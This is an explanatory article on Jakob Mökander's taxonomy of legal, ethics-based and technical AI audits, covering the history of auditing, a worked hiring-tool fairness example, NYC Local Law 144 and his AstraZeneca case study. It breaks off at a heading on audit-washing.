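# Mökander's taxonomy of legal, ethical and technical approaches to auditing AI

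## What is an AI audit, and why did Mökander classify the approaches to it?

An AI audit is a structured, independent check of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets a standard fixed in advance. The standard might be an accuracy target, a discrimination law or a company's own list of ethics principles. A consultant who reviews how a drug company oversees its AI is doing an AI audit. So is a computer scientist who, without being invited, sends thousands of queries to a search engine to see whether it treats men and women differently. The two have different aims and methods, and might not regard each other's work as auditing.

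Jakob Mökander, a researcher on AI governance, proposed classifying AI audits by their baseline, the standard the auditor checks the system against. The baseline can be technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethics principles, which makes the audit technical, legal or ethics-based.

Mökander published the scheme in 2023 in a review article, *Auditing of AI*. The article was also an editorial introducing a collection of six articles in the journal *Digital Society*, which give a fair idea of how mixed the field was. Hasan and colleagues reported lessons from four years of auditing AI for clients. Felländer and colleagues laid out a six-phase risk assessment, and Vetter and colleagues described Z-Inspection, a procedure in which experts from different backgrounds examine the ethical tensions in a particular system, such as one used in healthcare. Minkkinen and colleagues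 borrowed finance's idea of continuous auditing, in which software checks a system in near real time. Light and Panai examined the ethics principles themselves, and Gesmann-Nuissl and Kunitz dealt with European railway regulation.

Mökander spends little of the article on these contributions and most of it on the history of auditing, the reasons for the current demand for audits, and a map of the literature. The map divides the field by whether auditors test a system's outputs or examine the organisation that built it, by the baseline they audit against, and by whether each author calls for audits, designs them, carries them out or criticises them.

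Nearly the same taxonomy appears in the second chapter of Mökander's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). There he writes "automated decision-making systems" where the article has "AI systems", partly to avoid the questions about machine consciousness that the word "intelligence" raises. In the thesis as a whole, he examines the limits of ethics-based auditing and how to design procedures that work and that organisations can carry out. Five of its eight chapters rework co-authored journal articles. They cover the concept of ethics-based auditing, a case study, the role of auditing in the EU's proposed AI Act, ways of deciding which systems an audit should cover, and a blueprint for auditing large language models. The thesis excludes audits aimed purely at legal compliance, so the taxonomy also helps Mökander define his subject. He acknowledges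 in a footnote that the categories in his map of the literature overlap.

Mökander wrote the thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute under the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The institute records that the drug company AstraZeneca, whose AI audit he observed for the case study, fully funded his studentship. Mökander discloses this in the thesis and describes two safeguards: the university administered the money, and he told the company from the start that his work would be critical. *Auditing of AI* mentions only a Princeton fellowship in its funding note and declares no competing interests, though it cites the AstraZeneca audit as an example. AstraZeneca's funding matters more for the case study than for the taxonomy, which mostly sorts other people's work. Mökander has since moved into policy, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's undated profile, *Jakob Mökander*, lists him as director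 of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank.

### A definition in two parts

In the broadest sense, an audit is an independent examination of something by a person who then gives an opinion on it. Mökander starts from this textbook definition and finds it too loose for AI. He accepts, up to a point, that an AI system can be checked in the same way an auditor checks a company's transactions for correctness and legality, but he warns that analogies can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another. He therefore defines AI auditing by both its function and its method.

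AI auditing functions as a governance mechanism, a tool people use to influence how others behave. A regulator may want to know whether a system is legal, the company that makes the system may want to find risks before they cause harm, and a customer or investor may want to decide whether to deal with that company. Its method is a structured process of assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined standards, regulations or norms.

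Mökander places AI auditing where the two halves overlap. This excludes ethics training for software developers, which is a way of governing AI but involves no structured check against a standard. It also excludes an audit of a supermarket's accounts, which is a structured check but has nothing to do with AI. The phrase "past or present behaviour" means that, strictly, an auditor reports only on what a system or a company has done so far. Any confidence about future behaviour is an inference from that report.

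Four clarifications follow, and they do much of the work.

An audit can examine a person, an organisation, a technical system or some combination of these. If a hiring tool rejects too many qualified women, an auditor might examine the tool or ask why the company that built it never tested for this, and either would be an audit.

Mökander also distinguishes audits by their logic, following Brent Mittelstadt, who writes on the ethics of algorithms. In a functionality audit of a system that decides on loans, the auditor examines the rationale behind its decisions, such as why it turned down a particular applicant. In a code audit, the auditor reads the source code. In an impact audit, the auditor looks at effects, such as which groups the system refuses, how often, and how badly the refusals hurt them. Mökander regards these as complementary, which seems right, since a reader of the code could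 easily miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands of applicants. This clarification appears in the article but not in the otherwise very similar passage in the thesis.

Mökander's definition also requires the auditor to be operationally independent of whoever is under audit, though a company's internal audit department can qualify. This is a fairly weak requirement. At the end of the article he recommends independent third-party auditors, so his definition includes some audits that fall short of his own advice. He also reports an objection from Mona Sloane, a critic of current auditing practice, that audits commissioned by technology companies are not independent enough.

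Finally, an audit needs a baseline, a standard set before the auditor begins. This may be a legally binding regulation, an organisation's own values and policies, or a technical benchmark. Playing with a chatbot for an afternoon to see what goes wrong may be useful, but it isn't an audit under this definition because nobody has settled what counts as wrong. The three-way taxonomy builds on this requirement by sorting audits according to the kind of baseline they use.

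### Three older practices that share the name

Mökander classified the approaches because people were using the word "audit" for different things. He quotes Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), who complained in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that as audits multiplied it became "hard to pin down what audits actually entail". A company can announce that its system has passed an audit without outsiders being able to tell what the auditor examined or how thoroughly. At worst, the announcement protects a harmful system from further questions. Mökander accepts that some vagueness is inevitable in a young field that draws on so many disciplines, but he thinks history can clear up part of it. He goes back to three practices that shaped AI auditing: financial audits, safety audits and social scientists' audit studies.

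AI auditing takes its name from financial auditing. The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to the official examination of spoken accounts. Medieval auditors checked the honesty of people who handled money. Mökander dates the modern history of auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders needed a way to hold the professional managers who ran large firms to account. Parliament dropped the audit requirement in 1856, and many early auditors were not accountants. In the 1980s, auditors who had mainly verified past transactions began to examine how organisations worked, so that they could catch risks early and advise management on them.

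Mökander takes a less flattering view of auditing from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who wrote *The Audit Society* (1997). Power called the financial audit a "ritual of verification". Auditors do look for fraud, but on his account they mainly provide comfort. Investors and managers who have reason to distrust each other can do business because someone has gone through the books in an orderly way. Mökander thinks AI audits could build this sort of trust even where nobody can remove every risk. Power also saw a tension in the auditor's position, because auditors have to be independent of the firm they check but do their best work when it cooperates.

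Financial auditing strongly influences AI auditing, if only because accounting firms already sell AI audits. Mökander names Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC among them. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, which draws on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, reports that AI ethics audits followed the stages of a financial audit but tended to lack outside reporting and measures of success, and to involve the people affected very little.

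Safety audits began separately, in the factories of nineteenth-century Britain. Injury and death at work were common, workers formed unions to demand better conditions, and workplace inspections became one way of holding employers to account. Safety auditors compare what a business does with two baselines, its own stated policies and its legal duties, often in a single visit.

Mökander draws several lessons from safety auditing. Safety auditors combine methods such as checklists and interviews. Institutions such as the British Safety Council and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in the United States support them, and in 2023 he saw no equally solid support for AI auditors. Safety auditors know that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or from how people handle the equipment, and seldom from a broken part, so they study an organisation's habits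 as well as its machines. Food safety audits have reduced the number of incidents but not ended them, and an audit that turns into box-ticking can leave people less careful than before. Safety auditors also depend on the cooperation of the business they inspect and often struggle to get the evidence they need. Mökander expects AI auditors to have the same trouble, because intellectual property rights and privacy law limit what they may see.

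"Audit" has another meaning in the social sciences, where an audit study is a field experiment. Researchers vary one characteristic of otherwise similar people, who may be fictional, and record how others treat them. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) describes a classic variant in which researchers send fictional CVs to real employers. The best-known example is from 2004, when Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés, putting white-sounding names on some and Black-sounding names on others. Mökander reports that the résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to draw a callback. Since the résumés were otherwise similar, the names are the likely explanation for the gap. This would be hard to find out with a survey, because few employers will tell an interviewer that they discriminate, and some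 may not know that they do.

Employers in such a study have not agreed to take part. The study largely depends on this, but it raises ethical problems. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* notes that telling an employer about the experiment afterwards can cause distress or even legal trouble. Still, social scientists generally accept the method, and courts have found it lawful.

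The same technique also works on software. Mökander's example is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested systems that classify faces by gender and found them significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

The word "audit" causes trouble because it covers the work of both the accountant and the résumé researcher. The accountant works with the firm's consent and, if all goes well, provides reassurance, while the researcher works without consent and may expose an injustice. Mökander links this second tradition to activist research, which aims to change unequal conditions by bringing them to light, and he sees "deep tensions" between the motives behind the two traditions. Vecchione and colleagues lean towards the activist side. They stress the connection between algorithm audits and the social-science studies, which have their roots in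 racial equity, and add that some scholars think those studies have drifted from their original goals.

Mökander intends one definition to cover both financial audits and résumé studies, though it fits financial audits better. An accountant has written standards before examining the books. Researchers running a résumé study also have a standard, equal treatment, but they choose it themselves and the employer has never agreed to it. The definition can still cover these studies because it requires only that the standard exist beforehand, not that both sides agree on it.

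### Pressure from above and from below

Mökander attributes the spread of AI audits, and its timing, to two pressures. The pressure from above comes from lawmakers and public expectations. A 2021 New York City law lets employers use AI in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the system for bias within the previous year. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when he wrote, would require high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before anyone could sell or use them. Large online platforms also face external audits, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* examines the relevant provisions in the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

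Companies' self-interest adds bottom-up pressure for audits, because faults are usually cheaper to fix early and scandals are expensive. For example, the facial recognition firm Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media without permission, and a settlement later barred it from selling its technology to private companies in the United States.

In the thesis, Mökander calls the split between the two pressures a simplification, because even a voluntary step can be a reaction to outside pressure. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* supports this with interviews showing that the field grew quickly in anticipation of regulation, so at least some of the companies that volunteered for an audit were probably preparing for a law. Because governments and technology companies both have reasons to promote auditing, Mökander leaves it to academic researchers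 to find out whether audits work. In 2023 he judged that neither the claims made for audits nor the criticisms of them had much empirical support.

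## How are the legal, ethical and technical approaches told apart?

Mökander classifies audits by their baseline, the standard against which a system is judged, rather than by the auditor's tools or profession. Suppose an auditor measures how often a loan system wrongly rejects applicants. The audit is technical if she compares the error rate with an engineering specification and legal if she compares it with a discrimination statute, even if she runs the same code both times.

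### Three baselines

In a technical audit, the auditor measures properties such as accuracy, robustness and safety and compares them with a specification. The tools come from computer science and systems engineering and include model evaluation, where the auditor runs the system on test cases with known answers, and system verification, where engineers check that it meets its stated requirements. An auditor can test the system before release or keep testing it afterwards, as it processes new data. One of Mökander's examples is a procedure by Rhea and colleagues for testing how accurately recruitment software predicts applicants' personalities.

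A legal auditor checks whether a system's design and use comply with applicable regulations. These may include a data protection law such as the EU's GDPR, a discrimination law such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, a certification rule for medical software or a transparency duty in the EU AI Act. Lawmakers wrote some of these long before anyone used AI to screen job applicants, and legal scholars have argued about when and how they apply. Mökander's examples include a 2020 audit by Silva and colleagues of political advertising on Facebook.

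In an ethics-based audit, the auditor uses voluntary principles as the baseline for what a company ought to do beyond obeying the law. The company may write its own principles or adopt a set from a body such as the OECD. Researchers have developed procedures for checking transparency, fairness and accountability in this way. Mökander gives the example of AstraZeneca, which in 2021 hired an outside auditor to check its use of AI in drug development against its published principles.

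Mökander gives two reasons for this division. First, he wants readers to recognise the vocabulary, which policymakers already use. In 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI stipulated that AI systems should be lawful, ethical and technically robust. Second, the division separates audits that serve different purposes.

Other researchers have adopted all three categories. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses them, as does *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), which presents cryptographic proofs that let a company demonstrate facts about a model without revealing it. But the categories match the expert group's wording less closely than they seem to. *Can AI be Auditable?* defines "robust" as technically and environmentally robust, which is broader than anything Mökander's technical auditors measure. It also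 lists the seven requirements in the group's ethics guidelines, which include technical robustness and safety. An auditor who used those guidelines as an ethics baseline would have to test robustness, and by Mökander's criterion the whole audit would be ethics-based.

An audit's baseline only partly reveals its purpose, because it shows what the auditor checks but not why anyone wanted the check. A company can commission an audit against its own principles to reassure customers, and a campaign group can audit the same company against the same principles to expose harm. Mökander calls the first audit collaborative and the second adversarial, but counts both as ethics-based, so audits in the same category can have different purposes.

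### Testing the system or examining the organisation

Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. In a technology-oriented audit, which Mökander calls the narrow conception, the auditor feeds inputs to the system and studies the outputs. Ulloa and colleagues, for instance, built virtual agents that used search engines as a person would, and recorded the results. In a process-oriented audit, the broad conception, the auditor examines how an organisation trains its staff, assembles its data, tests its systems and monitors them after release.

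An outsider can often test a system's outputs without the provider's permission, so this method suits people looking for discrimination that a company doesn't want to discuss. A process-oriented auditor usually needs the company's help but has a better chance of finding the cause, such as unrepresentative training data or a test that nobody ran. Mökander sees no conflict between the two methods and thinks auditors should include output tests in broader reviews.

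Mökander calls the narrow kind "technology-oriented" in the abstract of *Auditing of AI* but "impact-oriented" in the passage that explains it. Verma and colleagues repeat the second term. "Technology-oriented" is the better term because Mökander already uses "impact audit" for an audit of a system's effects, and many narrow tests, such as measuring accuracy on a fixed dataset, reveal little about effects on people.

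Mökander presents the two divisions separately, but an auditor can combine any of the three baselines with either way of working, which makes six kinds of audit.

| Baseline | Technology-oriented | Process-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | Measuring a model's accuracy on test data | Reviewing how a developer tests its image recognition software |
| Legal requirements | Comparing a hiring tool's selection rates with a discrimination rule | Checking the data management and record-keeping that the EU AI Act requires |
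| Ethics principles | Using simulated searches to look for unequal treatment | Checking how a drug company runs its AI projects against its own principles |

AstraZeneca's audit was ethics-based and process-oriented, according to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024). The auditors reviewed the company's governance and looked closely at particular projects, but conducted no technical audits of individual AI systems. Both labels matter because someone who knew only that the audit was ethics-based could easily assume that the auditors had tested the company's models for bias.

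The process-oriented technical audit fits the taxonomy least well, because Mökander defines technical approaches as procedures that measure a system's properties. That definition almost rules out a technical audit of an organisation, which makes sense only if "technical specifications" can include standards for how engineers work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, might then belong in this category. But it could equally count as an ethics baseline, since much of it concerns transparency and accountability and companies can adopt it voluntarily.

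### One hiring tool, several verdicts

Much depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical case, a company uses a tool to decide which of 2,000 applicants to interview.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 280 |
| Applicants the tool advances | 300 | 210 |
| Qualified applicants it advances | 280 | 196 |

Suppose the contract with the vendor requires an accuracy of at least 85%. The tool makes the right call on 1,762 of the 2,000 applicants, counting both the qualified people it advances and the unqualified people it rejects, so it passes with 88.1%. A tool that rejected everyone would score 66%, so 88.1% is respectable but less impressive than it sounds. The tool is more accurate for women (90.2%) than for men (86.0%), so a technical auditor who broke the results down by sex would see no sign that women were doing badly.

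The US four-fifths rule gives a different result. The tool advances 30% of the men and 21% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. This does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still show that the method is related to the job and that the business needs it. The employer would have a decent argument here, since about 93% of both the men and the women the tool advances are qualified.

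The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and it may not last. NT Lakis reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the framework behind the guidelines conflicts with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July, with limited effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan.

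If the guidelines were rescinded, the Civil Rights Act would still apply. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act still protects workers from hiring tools that create unfair barriers. Burrows thinks the test is whether a tool measures what the job requires. So a legal auditor would still have a baseline without the four-fifths rule, though that baseline takes more judgement to apply.

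Local Law 144 in New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers have had to publish a summary of each audit and give candidates at least ten business days' notice, as Langley (2026) explains in *NYC Local Law 144*. The law sets no minimum score, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 can comply by publishing it, while failing to publish breaks the law even if the ratio is perfect. The figures in the table would not be enough for the audit. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI site, notes that auditors must also compare success rates by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex.

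It is hard to know how many employers comply. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a statement reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the city agency had trouble spotting violations, particularly when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Langley, whose firm works on bias audits, reports that the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. *NYC Local Law 144*, by Bryq, another vendor, says the agency identified no violations. The two accounts may differ because the one problem never became a formal violation. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations,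 according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Suppose the company has also promised, in its ethics principles, to treat men and women fairly. If that means selecting them at equal rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity, the tool fails because it selects 30% of men and 21% of women. If it means giving qualified men and qualified women the same chance, the tool passes because it advances 70% of each. A stricter measure, equalized odds, also requires equal error rates among the unqualified. The tool would narrowly fail that measure because it advances 3.3% of unqualified men and 1.9% of unqualified women. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an existing system that verifies both demographic parity and equalized odds without exposing the model, but the company still has to decide which measure it promised to meet.

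The two readings differ because 40% of the men are qualified but only 28% of the women are. The tool finds qualified people equally well in both groups, and the people it advances are equally likely to be qualified. The women's selection rate is therefore 0.70 times the men's, the same as the ratio of their qualification rates (28 divided by 40). This assumes that the company knows who is qualified. If it judged qualifications by a standard that undervalues women's experience, the matching 70% figures would mean very little.

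To reach a ratio of 0.80, the vendor would have to advance 30 more women. If it chose qualified women whom the tool had rejected, accuracy would rise to 89.6%, but about 81% of qualified women would advance, compared with 70% of qualified men. If it chose unqualified women, accuracy would fall to 86.6%, still above the specification, and 70% of both qualified women and qualified men would still advance. The second repair is worse, but it meets more of the formal requirements, since it satisfies the contract, the four-fifths rule and the promise to qualified applicants.

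*The argument for holistic AI audits* gives the example of an employer that adjusts scores after the fact until the groups have equal results. Changing scores according to a protected characteristic is illegal under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but an auditor who saw only the outputs might not notice, because the outcomes would look fair. To detect the change, an auditor would need a process-oriented audit, which examines how the company produced the scores.

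### Audits that are hard to file

Some of Mökander's examples fit the baseline criterion less well than the hiring case does. He files a 2012 study by Mikians and colleagues under legal approaches and describes it as a procedure for auditing unlawful price discrimination based on protected attributes. The researchers looked for signs that online shops varied their prices and search results depending on who seemed to be shopping and from where. For example, they compared the profile of an affluent customer with that of a bargain hunter. Wealth is not usually a protected attribute, and shops are often allowed to charge different customers different prices. A lawyer might use the study's evidence, but the study did not measure compliance with the law.

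The Facebook study by Silva and colleagues comes closer to a legal audit. Volunteers in Brazil installed a browser extension that collected the ads they saw, and the researchers trained a classifier to pick out the political ones. Some of these were missing from Facebook's public library of political ads. Mökander reports that the study found Facebook's ad delivery algorithm broke political advertising laws, but a missing ad only suggests that someone failed to declare it. To establish a breach, a legal auditor would still have to show that the ad was political under the statute and work out whether the advertiser or Facebook had to declare it.

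Verma and colleagues report that Li and Goel, in a 2024 review, add empirical audits and data audits to the legal, ethical and technical approaches. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) includes the same two additions in its list of five types: compliance, ethics-based, empirical, technical and data audits. In an empirical audit, the auditor studies pairs of inputs and outputs. In a data audit, the auditor reviews how an organisation collects and handles data.

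This list mixes baseline with method. "Empirical" describes how the auditor works, and "data" describes what the auditor examines. Verma and colleagues' example of an empirical audit is the 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white ones. Calling this audit empirical leaves out its baseline, a standard of equal treatment that the journalists chose themselves. In Mökander's terms it is technology-oriented, adversarial and most naturally ethics-based, though a lawyer could test the same numbers against a discrimination statute. Data audits fit his scheme too. Verma and colleagues tie them to laws such as the GDPR, so many are legal audits of an organisation's processes.

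The longer list is still useful, because a manager who orders a "data audit" will probably get what she wants, while it's less clear what she would get by ordering a "legal, process-oriented audit". But an audit can still fit more than one of the five types. For example, Züger and colleagues designed a method for assessing AI projects that claim to serve the public, using four interviews with a total of 218 questions. They class it as ethics-based with elements of empirical and technical audits.

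*The argument for holistic AI audits* distinguishes only two types, technical and governance audits. Under this scheme, the Local Law 144 audit is technical because the auditor examines outputs, while audits of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act are governance audits. Mökander treats Local Law 144 as an example of auditing for legal compliance, and by his criterion the platform audits would also be legal, since statutes impose the duties the auditors check. Most of this disagreement is verbal, because "technical" refers to a method in the two-type scheme and to a baseline in Mökander's. A buyer who asks for a technical audit should find out which meaning the seller intends.

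Mökander acknowledges that the boundaries between the three approaches are often blurry in practice. This reasonably explains the difficulty of classifying an audit with two baselines, such as one that checks a hiring tool against both the accuracy specification and the four-fifths rule. It is a weaker explanation for the price study, which had no clear legal baseline, or for a Local Law 144 bias audit, where the auditor reports a ratio but the law sets no minimum.

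## Where does ethics-based auditing fit, and what can it show?

In *Ethics-based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) limit ethics-based auditing to what people ought to do "over and above the existing regulation", so its scope changes when the law does. Suppose an employer in New York City promised in 2022 to tell job applicants when software would assess them. An auditor who checked that promise was doing an ethics-based audit. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to give such notice, so the same check is now a legal audit there, though it would still be ethics-based in a city with no such rule.

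Even at a given time and place, the border can be hard to find, because companies often promise things that the law already requires. AstraZeneca, for example, has a principle about respecting privacy and using data only in ways compatible with its intended use, and European data protection law demands much the same. An audit against that principle has a voluntary baseline, which makes it ethics-based by Mökander's main criterion, but much of it would not go beyond the law. Checking whether the baseline is voluntary is more practical than checking whether the audit goes beyond the law, because an auditor can read a list of principles but might need a lawyer in every country to tell her where the law stops.

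### Whose principles?

Mökander uses the term "ethics-based auditing" because "ethical auditing", which some researchers use, could mean auditing done ethically. "Ethical audit" also suggests that a system that passes is ethical, whereas an ethics-based auditor checks only whether a system or company lives up to certain principles. Mökander assumes that a company has already committed to a coherent set of principles. He doesn't compare different sets or ask whether companies are sincere about them, and he says that even a well-designed audit cannot guarantee a morally good outcome.

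A company that writes its own principles, as Google, Microsoft and AstraZeneca have, can choose ones that are easy to meet. It can also pick principles from different sources to justify what it already does, a practice called "ethics shopping". Mökander responds that an audit requires the company to state its principles publicly, where others can criticise them. This should help, though a vague principle is hard to criticise and easy to satisfy. For example, an auditor can check little about AstraZeneca's promise to treat people "fairly and equitably" until someone decides what it means.

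In a collaborative audit, the company gives the auditor access and has usually accepted the principles in advance. In an adversarial audit, an outsider tests the system without seeing its source code and often chooses the principle too. Either side can pick a convenient standard. A company may prefer a measure its system passes. Mökander also quotes Jack Bandy, who reviewed earlier audits of algorithms and warned that auditors "can almost always find some metric" that suggests discrimination. Bandy compares this to p-hacking, in which scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks significant. Mökander thinks adversarial audits are important, but advises auditors to develop collaborative ones because these are more likely to lead developers to improve the system.

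### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Mökander's main evidence about how such audits work comes from AstraZeneca, which employed more than 76,000 people. In November 2020 the company published principles for its use of data and AI, covering privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and benefit to society. It then hired a professional services firm, which Mökander had agreed not to name, as its outside auditor. He observed the preparations and the audit over 12 months. He sat in on weekly meetings and the auditors' sessions with staff, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once. The interviews lasted one to two hours, and he took notes instead of recording them so that people would feel comfortable.

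The audit began in the last quarter of 2021 and took 14 weeks. The auditors read sample documents and asked managers and developers open-ended questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. Auditors and staff together spent about 2,000 hours on it, roughly one person's working year. Mökander still calls the audit fairly light-touch. The auditors ran no technical tests and did not review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. This surprised some of the staff, one of whom told him, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

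AstraZeneca also had trouble deciding which systems the audit should cover. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add needless rules to well-established methods. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques. The company settled for a list of examples, which excluded a statistical test that someone runs while analysing data but included an automated test that assigns patients to different arms of a clinical trial.

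The list helped managers classify the systems they knew about, but it didn't give the company an inventory of its AI. The auditors therefore depended on AstraZeneca's business areas to identify and select projects for close review. This seems a more serious weakness than the lack of a definition. A business area could have put forward its best-run projects, and the auditors would have had no full list to compare them with, though Mökander does not allege that this happened.

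Systems from outside partners were even harder to examine. When the auditors asked about the training data for one of them, an employee said that the partner held the data and that attempts to get it had failed. Mökander warns that a company with stricter rules for the systems it builds than for those it buys may outsource its risky projects.

At AstraZeneca, researchers understood risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. When the audit took place, some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document that turned the principles into working rules. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, the journal version of the case study, concludes that the main difficulties were those of corporate governance in general, whereas earlier research had concentrated on metrics and visualisation tools.

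### What the AstraZeneca audit could verify

An auditor who examines only processes can verify claims about how a company manages quality, such as whether its developers follow the steps they are meant to. Mökander says in the case study that without technical tests, auditors cannot verify claims about the effects self-learning systems may have over time. In the conclusion of the thesis, he says more broadly that without such tests they cannot verify claims about AI systems.

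The narrower claim, that documents can reveal some facts about a system but not how well it performs, is easier to defend. An auditor might establish from documents alone that developers trained a system only on data from European patients, but she could not establish how well it works for patients elsewhere. So even if the auditors had found every process in order, AstraZeneca's audit would give little reason to believe that the company's AI treats people fairly.

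Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the process review either, because the auditors' firm kept the procedure a trade secret. Mökander considers this a failing because he thinks auditors should disclose their methods.

He also did not measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved, but he did see it change what people did. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because an audit was coming, and business areas set up controls so that they would have something to show. Several interviewees thought preparing for the audit was taking up too much attention.

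AstraZeneca funded the research and controlled Mökander's access, and he acknowledges that the company had an interest in being associated with work on responsible AI. Staff asked him for advice on problems he was there to study, including how to set the audit's scope. He did not give his opinion and referred them to other sources. After the audit, he worked with the company on ways of classifying AI systems, which became a chapter of the thesis. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) also draws lessons from the drug industry. Three of the five people who wrote it worked in AstraZeneca's R&D Data Office, the team whose activities he had observed.

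These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't discredit the study. A sponsor is unlikely to have asked him to report that staff were unaware of the rules or that nobody tested the models. He also claims that companies have strong incentives to undergo these audits and that AstraZeneca's efforts are highly representative of those at other large firms. These more favourable conclusions need more support. He discussed the subject with many other organisations, but he studied only one audit closely, at a company that had volunteered for it.

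### The limits of ethics-based auditing

Mökander and Floridi listed 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing in 2021. In his thesis, Mökander expanded the list to 18. He removed the need to balance ethics with incentives for innovation and added three constraints: it is hard to decide which systems to cover, audits take time and money, and employees may have little interest in taking part. All three had come up at AstraZeneca, where his interviews suggested that developers would rather build new systems than document old ones or meet auditors.

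Mökander calls some limits conceptual because neither better technology nor better policy can easily remove them. Conflicting definitions of fairness are an example. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a lender approves the same share *t* of the applicants who would repay a loan and the same share *f* of those who would not. If a share *p* of one group would repay, that group's overall approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the share in the other group is *q*, the two approval rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*p* − *q*).

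This gap is zero only if the groups are equally likely to repay or if the lender approves good and bad risks equally often, in which case its assessments are useless. So when the groups' repayment rates differ, a lender that can tell good risks from bad at all cannot equalize both error rates and approval rates across the groups. Much the same conflict arose with the hiring tool in the previous section.

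An auditor can measure fairness by either definition but cannot settle which one the lender should use. Mökander and Floridi call this a political question. They hope that auditing will at least lead to choices that a company can defend in public. That is a reasonable aim, but the public has to hear about the choice, and AstraZeneca's audit was written for the company's own decision-makers.

Further research may ease the technical limits. AI systems can be hard to interpret and may behave differently in use than in tests. An audit can also become out of date soon after it ends if developers constantly revise their software.

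Economic and social limits come from people's incentives. The cost of an audit may burden small companies most, and a company under pressure to cut that cost may reduce the audit to box-ticking. It may also cheat, and Mökander gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests.

The institutional limits are mostly problems for policymakers. It's unclear who should audit whom, and AI systems cross borders more easily than rules do. Auditors may also lack basic information. For instance, if they don't know applicants' race, they can't tell whether a system disadvantages a racial group.

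### What ethics auditors said about their work

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, which draws on interviews with 34 people at 23 organisations, suggests that AstraZeneca's audit was not unusual. Ten of the organisations did governance audits, broadly the kind AstraZeneca had, five audited algorithms, and four did both. The other four sold auditing software. Auditors' reports, like the one at AstraZeneca, were mostly for readers inside the company.

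The auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, which are easier to treat as technical matters than principles such as benefit to society. They spent more effort on identifying risks than on reducing them. The paper links the narrow choice of principles to regulators' emphasis on technical risks. If that is right, ethics auditors have mostly worked on issues close to those the law covers and have done little on issues further from the law, where ethics-based auditing should matter most.

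Some auditors had not thought about how to measure success until the interviewers asked. Several built models for their clients. One was pleased to have dropped 20 features from a client's model, which greatly reduced its disparate impact, the difference in outcomes between groups. An auditor who has redesigned a model is badly placed to judge it independently, though the changes may have improved it. Many interviewees doubted that they were doing "true" auditing. One said that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits" because they had not yet set up any AI governance.

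These interviews took place between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and the EU's AI Act became law, so practice may have changed a good deal since. All the interviewees worked in the private sector, so the study provides little evidence about adversarial audits by journalists or campaigners.

### Audit-washing

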